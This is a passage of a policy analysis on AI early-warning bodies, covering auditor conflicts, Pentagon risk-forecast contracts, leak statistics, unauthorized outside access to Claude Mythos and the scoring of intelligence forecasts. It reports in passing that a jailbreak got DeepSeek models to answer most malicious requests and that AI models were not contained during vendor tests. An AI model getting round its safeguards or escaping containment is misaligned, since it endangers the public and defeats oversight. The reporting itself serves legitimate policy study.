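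*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose all their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes a waiting period for people moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or certify products and could gain work if auditing grew, though the proposals would restrict these organisations too. A waiting period would make it harder to recruit auditors, because so much of the expertise is inside the developers. The White House kept Collin Burns out of CAISSI, and a strict waiting period would have done the same.

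A firm may also have a conflict of interest if it advises a safety institute while selling AI to other customers. The British company Faculty has done testing for UK AISI, but it also builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies and has helped customers adopt OpenAI's models. In January 2026, the consulting firm Accenture, which sells AI services on a much larger scale, agreed to buy Faculty. An alarming result could make Faculty's other customers more reluctant to buy AI, but it could also bring Faculty more testing work, so it is hard to say which way the conflict would bias its findings. No public evidence shows that either incentive changed them. UK AISI could reduce the risk by having its own staff repeat some of a contractor's tests and by not having firms test models from developers they work with.

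### The Pentagon's risk forecasts

The US Defense Department has hired AI developers themselves to warn it about future AI. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, mainly to build prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* is based on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The documents show that the companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of future models.

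The contracts' justification for this is that developers have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology and can help the department "to avoid strategic surprise". This is reasonable, because developers see their own results months before anyone else, and an outsider who had never seen an unreleased model would probably make worse forecasts.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies have a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. In her view, developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A developer may well sell more AI to the Pentagon by convincing it that foreign rivals are close behind.

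The contracts worsen this conflict because the companies also agreed to advise the department on its strategy for adopting AI. A developer could forecast a danger and then recommend its own next model as the defence. Google was also due to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI, and alarming briefings could help its sales.

But developers do not always exaggerate. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 were real, and the warning led to restrictions on the companies' own research. Anthropic also sounded less worried in public than in private about the speed of its AI research. Khlaaf's criticism may apply more to distant threats from rivals than to immediate problems with a developer's own products, which the developer has more reason to play down.

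The Pentagon could test this by asking for forecasts with dates and probabilities, such as the chance that any model will be able to break into a specified type of network unaided within a year. It could compare them with forecasts from people who have nothing to sell, and later with what happened. These comparisons would make it easy to spot a company that always predicted more danger from its rivals than from itself.

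### The government as customer and promoter

A government that buys AI also has reason to overlook its dangers. The Intercept obtained two documents in which the Defense Department asked OpenAI to reduce how often its model refused military requests. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Even so, a department that wants fewer refusals may not be the best judge of whether a model's safeguards are strict enough.

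A government can also find it hard to give up a model it depends on. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had banned the company's services. If a tester had found a serious danger in those models during the war, some commanders would have had strong reasons to dispute the finding.

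A conflict of interest can also lead an agency to overstate risks when it falls out with a supplier. Hegseth's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic came out of a contract dispute. An agency in such a dispute can use safety claims to pressure the company, and outsiders may struggle to tell these claims from real warnings.

The Commerce Department has a similar conflict of interest because it helps American companies sell abroad and also houses CAISI, which tests their models. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could also move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, but moving it to the Defense Department or the NSA would put it under an agency that buys the companies' models instead of one that promotes them.

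## Do contractors leak more than government staff?

The public record does not show that contractors leak more than government staff. Contractors account for about 31% of recent American espionage cases among people in government-linked jobs, and they held about 30% of active security clearances in 2015. The cases are too few to rule out a large difference in either direction. The number of people who know a secret probably matters more than who employs them, and AI developers already share secrets with many outside firms.

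### What would a warning body hold?

| What it would hold | Who would want it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Foreign states, criminals, curious hobbyists | Use an ability before defenders are ready for it |
| Methods of attack, such as unpatched software flaws | Criminals, foreign intelligence services | Break into systems before anyone fixes them |
| Weapons-related findings | Terrorists, states with weapons programmes | Learn which model would help them most |
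| Developers' trade secrets | Rival developers, foreign states | Copy training methods |
| Advance knowledge of a warning | Investors, gamblers | Trade before the public hears |

Some of these people already target developers. Hackers stole product secrets from OpenAI in 2023, and a specialist quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* said state-backed groups and mercenaries were pursuing AI companies' research, models and client lists. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets, which OpenAI disputes.

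Insiders can also be tempted to profit from confidential information. OpenAI fired an employee for using it on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 bets on OpenAI-related events since March 2023 as suspected insider trades, though suspicious timing is not proof. Staff at an early-warning operator would know about much bigger events, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that moved markets in December 2026.

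The damage from a leak lasts longer for some secrets than for others. Advance knowledge of a warning is worthless once the warning is public, and knowledge of a software flaw loses most of its value when people install the fix. But nobody can take back a copied model or a leaked method for making a weapon.

An operator that uses only public evidence, like the Loss of Control Observatory, has much less confidential information to leak. But Bollinger and colleagues want cloud companies to share data with independent monitors, and a monitor holding those companies' records would be a more attractive target.

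### The best-known cases

Edward Snowden worked for the NSA through the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the secrets he had copied. USIS, a private company, had done one of his background checks. But the CIA had employed him directly before any contractor did.

Harold Martin, another contractor, allegedly took 50 terabytes of data over two decades and kept it in his home, car and shed (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019, *The Resource Exfiltration Project*). He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping secret material, but prosecutors never showed that he had passed any of it on. In 2017, Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor at an NSA site, sent a news outlet one classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

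Government staff have done at least as much harm. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and at least ten people spying for the United States died as a result. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 750,000 documents in 2010. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, shared classified documents about the war in Ukraine with an online chat group and received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

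Manning and Teixeira were both junior, but their jobs gave them access to far more than they needed. Snowden had similarly broad access because he helped run the NSA's computer systems. An AI warning body could also give too much access to any employee or contractor who maintains its computers.

### Are contractors over-represented?

To compare rates, we need to know how many contractors had access to secrets as well as how many betrayed them. On 1 October 2015, contractors made up 861,428 of the 2,865,402 people with access to classified information, or 30%, according to ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. Four years later, people listed as contractors made up 32% of the total and 38% of those with Top Secret access, according to figures in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The 2019 figures also include about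 309,000 people in an "other" category that mixes staff and contractors, so contractors' true share of the total was between 32% and 43%.

The best match for these figures is a Defense Department study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), which used public sources to study 209 people. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 14 were contractors, 15 were civil servants and 16 were in the armed forces. Another 20 had jobs unrelated to espionage, and the jobs of two are unknown. Contractors were 14 of the 45 people in government-linked jobs, or 31%, almost exactly their share of clearances in 2015.

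But with only 45 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the contractors' share runs from about 20% to 46%. If contractors held 30% of clearances throughout the period, they could have been anywhere from about half to about twice as likely as government staff to commit espionage.

Contractors may not have held 30% of clearances throughout. Herbig found that their share of offenders roughly doubled after 1990, and thought the likely reason was that the government hired contractors after the September 2001 attacks. If contractors held only 20% of clearances on average between 1990 and 2015, they were about 1.8 times as likely as government staff to offend. Clearances are also an imperfect measure of opportunity, because 29 of the 67 offenders had no clearance when they began offending. Many people without a clearance relied on an accomplice who had access.

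Jaros and colleagues studied 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material, and their results are more favourable to contractors. They counted 44 members of the armed forces, 18 federal employees and 12 contractors, so contractors made up 16% of these three groups. But they included only people convicted by the end of 2017, which excludes Snowden, who fled to Russia, and Martin and Winner, who pleaded guilty later. Adding all three would raise the contractors' share to about 19%. Many of the cases date from the 1980s and 1990s, before the boom in outsourcing.

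Neither study can include people who were never caught. Both rely on public information, as does DHRA's *Espionage and Other Compromises of National Security 1975-2008*, a Defense Department collection of 139 cases. If agencies watch contractors more closely than their own staff, or prosecute them more readily, contractors will look worse than they are. Counting offenders also treats Winner's leak of a single report as equal to Ames's nine years of spying.

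Official secrecy makes the comparison harder. The government left the split between contractors and employees out of its clearance report for 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2018), and a spokesman said the omitted details might have helped adversaries. Herbig and three of the later study's four authors worked for Northrop Grumman, a large defence contractor. There is no sign that this affected their counts, and Herbig lists all 209 people by name, so others can check that count.

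### Theft by hackers

Hackers can steal secrets without a disloyal employee's help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University linked insiders to about 23% of electronic crimes, according to INSA (2021), an association of intelligence agencies and contractors. That figure covers many kinds of crime, so it is only weak evidence about state secrets.

One of the worst known thefts was from a public agency. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials suspected China. The files described people's debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which could help a foreign intelligence service recruit or blackmail them. OPM's inspector general had warned about its poor security for years, and the agency's director resigned.

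Private firms have also lost military secrets. The Washington Post reported that in early 2018 hackers working for the Chinese government stole 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a new anti-ship missile. The contractor had kept this highly sensitive material on an unclassified network.

The OPM theft was partly a contractor's failure too, because the hackers used the login details of an employee at KeyPoint, which did background checks for the agency. In August 2026 former officials and security experts gave a similar mix of reasons why AI agents might accidentally break into government networks: ageing systems, contractors and the agencies' own use of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). An agency that brought early warning in-house would have fewer outside accounts to protect, but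 it would still depend on the government's old computers.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

The clearest AI case so far involved a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of Claude Mythos to a limited group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for the contractor. They also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies recruit and train.

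Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration from its source, who said the group had used Mythos regularly but not for hacking, and could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). But the group reportedly still had access as of 23 April, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

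Before that, Anthropic itself had mistakenly left details of the model in a database that anyone could open, which is how Fortune first learned that the model existed.

The NSA and CAISI also had access to Mythos by April, and no similar leak from either has become public. This is only slight evidence that agencies are safer, because far fewer people there probably used the model and an agency might keep a leak secret. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". He also believed China must have obtained the model but offered no direct evidence.

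Arithmetic supports Lindner's main point. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with 20 people and 86% with 2,000. If the 20 were contractors, each twice as likely to leak, the chance would be only about 4%. A small team of contractors could therefore be less likely to leak than a large government department.

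A commercial intelligence provider has a particular problem with secrecy because it earns money by telling many customers what it knows. It could sell general warnings widely and limit the dangerous details to a few staff, but some customers, such as hedge funds, would pay most for those details.

When several developers use the same vendor, its weaknesses affect all of them. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three companies involved the same outside testing company. Those incidents were failures to contain AI models during tests, not thefts by outsiders, but a thief who broke into such a vendor might reach several developers' secrets at once.

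Employing everyone directly would not solve the problem of leaks. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a device in a conference room to record discussions of the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Researchers then called for tighter limits on what AI companies' employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

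### What protection costs

**Secure rooms** protect secrets by excluding phones and ordinary internet connections. This also cuts testers off from colleagues, new software and often the model itself, which usually runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The developer would have to install the model on a classified network before testers could use it there.

Physical searches would also help. Jaros and colleagues knew how 45 offenders had removed material, and 24 of those offenders had carried it out in a bag or under their clothes. Searches would not have stopped the ten offenders who memorised what they took. In 1985 a commission proposed letting guards search everyone's bags, but the Defense Department did not adopt the idea, presumably because more than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon each day. A warning body with 50 staff could easily search everyone.

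Security clearances exclude some risky people, but they take time. In 2015, the NSA took up to 134 days to complete the fastest 90% of its Top Secret cases, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took up to 395. At the six agencies that reported figures for both groups, 1,284 contractor cases had lasted more than a year, compared with 687 for government staff. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not give the totals needed to compare rates.

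The Defense Department also requires anyone with a clearance to be a US citizen, which excludes many of the AI researchers who work in the United States. And vetting cannot predict who will change. In 74 of the 83 cases they studied, Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that the offender had taken the job in order to steal. In 32 cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, so attentive colleagues may be as useful as a background check.

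After Snowden's leaks and a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, the US government cut the number of people with clearances from 5.1 million in 2013 to just over 4 million in 2016, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). This reduced the number of people who could leak classified information, but also the number who could read a classified warning.

**Reports at a lower classification** let more people read a warning. Analysts write a second version that leaves out how they got the information and any detail that would help an attacker. Readers then have to take the conclusion on trust and may not know what to fix first, as with the NSA's encryption warning.

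Redaction has the same drawback, as with METR's report on Anthropic. An operator could reduce it by showing the full evidence to a few cleared reviewers who had no part in the work, and publishing whether they agreed.

**Trading bans** bar people from profiting from a warning. OpenAI forbids its employees to use confidential information for personal gain, and US insider-trading law covers federal employees too. But an employer can't easily trace an anonymous bet or a tip to a relative. Bans can also discourage the people who most need a warning from accepting it early. An investment bank that learned of a flaw in a cloud company's systems might have to stop trading that company's shares, so it could prefer to wait for the public announcement.

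### Leaks and whistleblowing

A lawful whistleblower reports wrongdoing to someone entitled to hear it, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, while a leaker gives protected information to someone not entitled to receive it. But a disclosure's legality doesn't determine whether it does more harm than good, and some illegal leaks have exposed real abuses.

In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the mass collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed, was illegal. But the House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and that many concerned military and intelligence work abroad.

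Datasets on leaks do not clearly make this distinction. The 83 offenders in the Defense Department study include Thomas Drake, an NSA official who objected to domestic spying. He complained through official channels before speaking to a reporter. The government dropped its most serious charges, and he pleaded guilty to misusing a government computer, a minor offence.

Contractors have had weaker legal protection than officials. Since 1998 US law has let both take an urgent concern about intelligence work to Congress through an inspector general, but Congress fully extended protection against retaliation to intelligence contractors only in January 2018. Snowden said he had lacked such protection in 2013. A contractor's employee who expects to be fired for making an official complaint has more reason to go to a journalist.

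The staff of private AI evaluators may face the same choice. California now protects safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but its law is written for the developers' own employees. A government agency that hires an evaluator could put similar protection in the contract and name an official outside the agency to whom staff may report a suppressed finding. Staff could then disclose that a dangerous result exists without revealing the method behind it.

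## Are commercial analysts more accurate than government ones?

Nobody seems to have asked government analysts and commercial intelligence providers the same questions and scored both sets of answers. In the closest comparison, outside forecasters beat US intelligence analysts, but much of their lead came from how researchers combined the forecasts. Most evidence on commercial providers is about coverage rather than accuracy. Two leading firms that followed the same hackers reported almost entirely different traces of them. No AI monitor, public or private, appears to have published a scored record of its warnings.

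### How to score a forecast

An analyst is well calibrated if, at every level of probability, events happen about as often as the analyst predicted. For example, over many forecasts, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. A single 70% forecast is not necessarily wrong if the event doesn't happen.

A well-calibrated analyst may still be unable to tell which AI models are dangerous. Suppose 3 out of 10 models can find serious software flaws unaided. Analyst A gives every model a 30% chance of having this ability, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the three that have it. Analyst B gives those three an 80% chance and the other seven 10%. B's forecasts distinguish the two groups, though B should have been more confident.

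The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21, and B scores (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.019.

Researchers often write the Brier score as the uncertainty of the events, minus discrimination (how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't), plus calibration error. If a share *p* of the events happen, their uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*).

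| Analyst | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Warnings are harder to score than most forecasts. An analyst who never raises an alarm can still get an excellent score. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, giving every model a 0% chance of being dangerous earns a Brier score of 0.01, even though those forecasts don't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. An average score also doesn't account for the consequences of each error, and one mistake like the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons can matter more than hundreds of correct forecasts.

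A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because the attack may never come if the warning leads engineers to fix the flaw. Analysts often warn only that something "could" happen, which no outcome can disprove.

### The Canadian forecasts

The best evidence that government analysts can forecast well comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of the reports, the analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division later checked whether the predicted events had happened.

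Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political forecasters in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at predicting which events would happen.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. The researchers found that they could correct much of this afterwards, for example by treating a 75% forecast as 90%. They warned other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

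The main score excludes the roughly 16% of forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to turn into a number. Treating these as 50% forecasts raised the score only to 0.097. The score also excludes about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear, and including those made little difference either.

A follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that the analysts scored well because they forecast easy things. But both studies concern Canadian strategic intelligence, where analysts can draw on long experience of a region. AI analysts have far fewer past cases to learn from.

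### The classified prediction market

US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network in 2010. Participants used points to trade shares in possible events. For example, a share might be worth one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. If that share sold for 0.6 points, the market's estimate of the chance of a test was 60%. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

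*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared this market with 41 intelligence reports, each giving the agreed view of experts from several agencies. Stastny and Lehner turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability they implied for each question.

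On average, the reports' implied probabilities were 41.6 percentage points from the outcome, and the market's were 30.2 points away. Someone who always said 50% would have been 50 points away. The reports overestimated how often events would happen. Of the 24 events they seemed to rate as 60–80% likely, only 8 occurred. The market's probabilities were also too high in that range, where 4 of 15 events occurred.

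The market's participants had newer information because they saw the questions weeks or months after the analysts had finished the reports. But the market's lead in accuracy was smaller where the delay was longer, so newer information probably does not explain all of it.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected more seriously that the study may have tested the five readers instead of the reports. Each reader gave a personal forecast before estimating what the report implied, and the two were strongly correlated. The personal forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, and the market scored 0.188, a difference that was not statistically significant. If five analysts working separately could match the market, the wisdom of crowds had not added much. As a solution, Mandel proposed giving the same questions directly to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. Stastny and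 Lehner published a reply.

The study is better evidence that the reports were unclear. At least two readers assessed 83 of the questions, and their estimates differed by 50 points or more on 22 of them. An official could have read a report as a serious warning while a colleague read it as reassurance. The reports still contained useful analysis. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's apparent forecast after reading it, and the reader's own forecast became more accurate in 32 of them.

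A public agency can pay for a promising forecasting method and still make little use of its results, as the agencies did with the market. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had written or used intelligence and knew about the government's forecasting projects. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market, whose funding ran out in 2020. When asked how such projects could last, 60% of the interviewees raised bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts, and 56% raised a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Only 8% mentioned that the tools were hard to use.

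### Did outsiders beat analysts who had secret information?

From 2010 to 2015 the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid teams of academics to compete at forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It trained volunteers, put some of them in teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

A government study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the project's forecasts with the classified market's on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project. Many people later cited this as proof that superforecasters were about 30% better than analysts with access to secrets.

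The study did not show that. The winning method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, weighted each person by past accuracy and other traits, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came from a market that did none of this. When the outsiders also used a market, their lead was about 10% and not statistically significant (Institute for Progress, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, 2023). *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), an earlier review involving the same researchers, adds that a simple average of the outsiders' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no data directly compare superforecasters in a market with the analysts, and that the company's website had added to the confusion.

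The claim about secrets goes back to a November 2013 Washington Post column, which quoted an unnamed participant as saying that top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepted messages. But the two groups also differed in their training and methods. A reader of the 2022 review pointed out that the analysts may have been answering questions outside their specialities, so an expert on East Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble. To test whether secrets help, the agencies could give classified material to half of a group of similar analysts and ask them all the same questions.

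Secret information seems to have helped US intelligence predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. US intelligence was calling the risk notable by early December 2021 and later called it very high. The Institute for Progress reports that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February. They could see satellite pictures of Russian troops, but not the intelligence on Russia's plans.

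### What two leading providers missed

Commercial cyber intelligence is the closest existing business to early warning of dangerous AI. Providers sell reports on hacking groups, along with "indicators", which are traces such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Customers search their own networks for these traces.

Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the indicators that two leading providers published from 2013 to 2018. Both providers claimed to follow 22 of the same hacking groups. On average, 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for these groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator appeared in both, one provider published it about a month after the other on average. Subscriptions to the market leaders cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

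A rough calculation shows how much each provider might have been missing. If each one independently found the same share *c* of all the indicators, the overlap would be *c*/(2 − *c*) of everything that either found. An overlap of 4.0% would mean that each had found about 8% of the total, and 2.5% would mean about 5%. The providers probably were not independent, because they had different customers and so saw different networks. If they mostly looked in different places, each could have found much more than 8%.

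This is evidence of incomplete coverage rather than error, because every indicator in both feeds could have been correct. No one has a full list of malicious activity to check them against. The feeds also had almost no overlap with four free lists. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), an earlier study of public and commercial feeds, found serious limits in what customers could use them for.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. These customers worried less about missing threats than about wasting their analysts' time, and they liked small, selective feeds because these produced fewer false alarms. That may be sensible for their own companies, but similar customers would push a provider of AI warnings to set a higher threshold for issuing them than is good for society.

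### Attacks on people who cannot pay

Providers also choose which attacks to write about. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. According to iGuRu (2020), only 82 of the company reports (13%) mentioned threats to civil society, such as attacks on activists and charities, and 22 concentrated on them. Most of the independent centres' reports did.

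The researchers argue that companies use their free reports as advertising. A report on a clever attack against a bank or a government shows likely customers what the company can do, whereas a charity can seldom afford its services. In October 2018 Citizen Lab, a university research group rather than a company, revealed spyware on the phone of the Saudi dissident Omar Abdulaziz. He had been working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered the day after Citizen Lab's report.

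The 13% figure alone does not show that companies neglected civil society, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targeted civil society. The independent centres also chose what to study, and many exist partly to protect activists. The researchers therefore examined three hacking campaigns against civil society in detail and found selective reporting even in the case where they least expected it.

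Paid reports may be less selective. In the paid reports that Bouwman and colleagues examined, civil society was the third most common target, after government and finance. Those reports came from only two providers, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But if paying customers do get fuller coverage, the public could not rely on a company's free reports to learn about every danger it knew of.

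### Who foresaw the invasion of Ukraine?

Some private firms also expected Russia to invade. Tucker and Robson-Morrow (2025), in *Intelligence outsourcing for non-traditional clients*, report that the security company Global Guardian urged its clients to leave 31 days before the invasion. Another firm, Sibylline, warned its clients and then gave companies with interests in the region free access to its reports. These warnings were practical and probably saved lives.

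However, these examples are weak evidence of better forecasting. The Global Guardian example comes from the company's own case study. Its warning would have come on 24 January, the day after the US State Department ordered the families of embassy staff to leave Ukraine. By then, any firm could have reached the right conclusion by taking American officials seriously. A fair test would also count the firms that expected no invasion and earlier false alarms.

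Freethink's *How technology has transformed private espionage* argues that some private firms can now outperform government agencies. It says that private analysts foresaw unrest during the Arab Spring by watching social media, and that US agencies later asked some of them how they had done it. The intelligence historian Calder Walton told Freethink that the NSA and its British counterpart no longer had any capabilities that private companies lacked. The article supports its argument with opinions and success stories but no scored forecasts. It also reports that the oil company BP's security team did not foresee the 2013 attack on a gas plant that BP helped to run in Algeria.

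A commercial forecaster can choose to publish its scores. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports results for all 1,141 markets that the forecasting company Hypermind had settled since May 2014. Hypermind's probabilities were on average within one percentage point of how often events happened, and its Brier scores were 45.6% better than chance. Hypermind did the analysis itself, but customers can learn far more from results for every market than from a list of successes.

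### Three tests of DeepSeek's models

Several organisations have tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models. None needed special access, so access explains little of the difference between their results.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. Some tests were public, and CAISI developed others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model completed over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, then answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

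METR estimated how long a software task each model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models, including R1-0528, were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. In January 2025, Cisco, which sells products to protect AI systems, and university researchers tried 50 harmful requests on the original R1, which refused none of them.

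All three results are broadly consistent with DeepSeek's models being months behind the best American ones and having weak safeguards. A public agency, a non-profit and a company reached compatible conclusions with different methods, so there is no sign here that one kind of tester was more skilled.

The choice of American models for comparison made a bigger difference. In Cisco's test, Meta's Llama 3.1, an open American model, answered 96% of the harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 86%. The four American models CAISI tested were newer and did not include Llama. A reader could easily conclude from CAISI's results that weak safeguards were a Chinese problem, and from Cisco's that they were common. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced CAISI's findings as proof that "American AI dominates".

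Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called CAISI's report political and pointed out that it had found no spyware or hidden backdoors. But a model with weak safeguards can help criminals even if it has no backdoor. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had written in *Nature* that R1's safety without filters was moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and that the filters on DeepSeek's service made it safer. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without those filters, so CAISI's warning was still useful.

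CAISI evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. Budd cited both DeepSeek evaluations in his letter to the White House.

### Forecasts of AI progress

These tests measured what a model could already do. An early-warning operator also has to predict what will come next, and the scored evidence on such forecasts is discouraging. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, which had a good average record on other subjects. Its forecasters expected the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

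Expertise may help more with AI than with politics. In 2022, technicalities and colleagues suggested this, though they thought it only 40% likely that AI specialists keen on forecasting would be a better choice than generalists. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked superforecasters and specialists to predict scores on several AI tests. Both groups expected slower progress than there was, but the specialists gave the actual results a higher average probability, 24.6% compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

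Experts have predicted dangerous capabilities too late as well. In another of the institute's studies, most participants did not expect AI to match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. A test showed that a model had already done so by April 2025.

The government institutes and private evaluators could start building records of scored forecasts now. For example, UK AISI could publish the probability that an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos on a particular set of hacking exercises by a given date, then run the exercises on each new model. If the forecast was sensitive, the institute could give a sealed copy to an outside auditor and publish it once it was safe to release.

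### Skill, access and choice of subject

This evidence doesn't show that companies employ better analysts than governments. The Canadian officials had excellent scores, and much of the American outsiders' lead came from the way the Good Judgment Project combined forecasts. The project was working for the government, which suggests that an agency can buy good forecasting if it sets clear questions and scores the answers. The agency must then persuade its own staff to use the forecasts.

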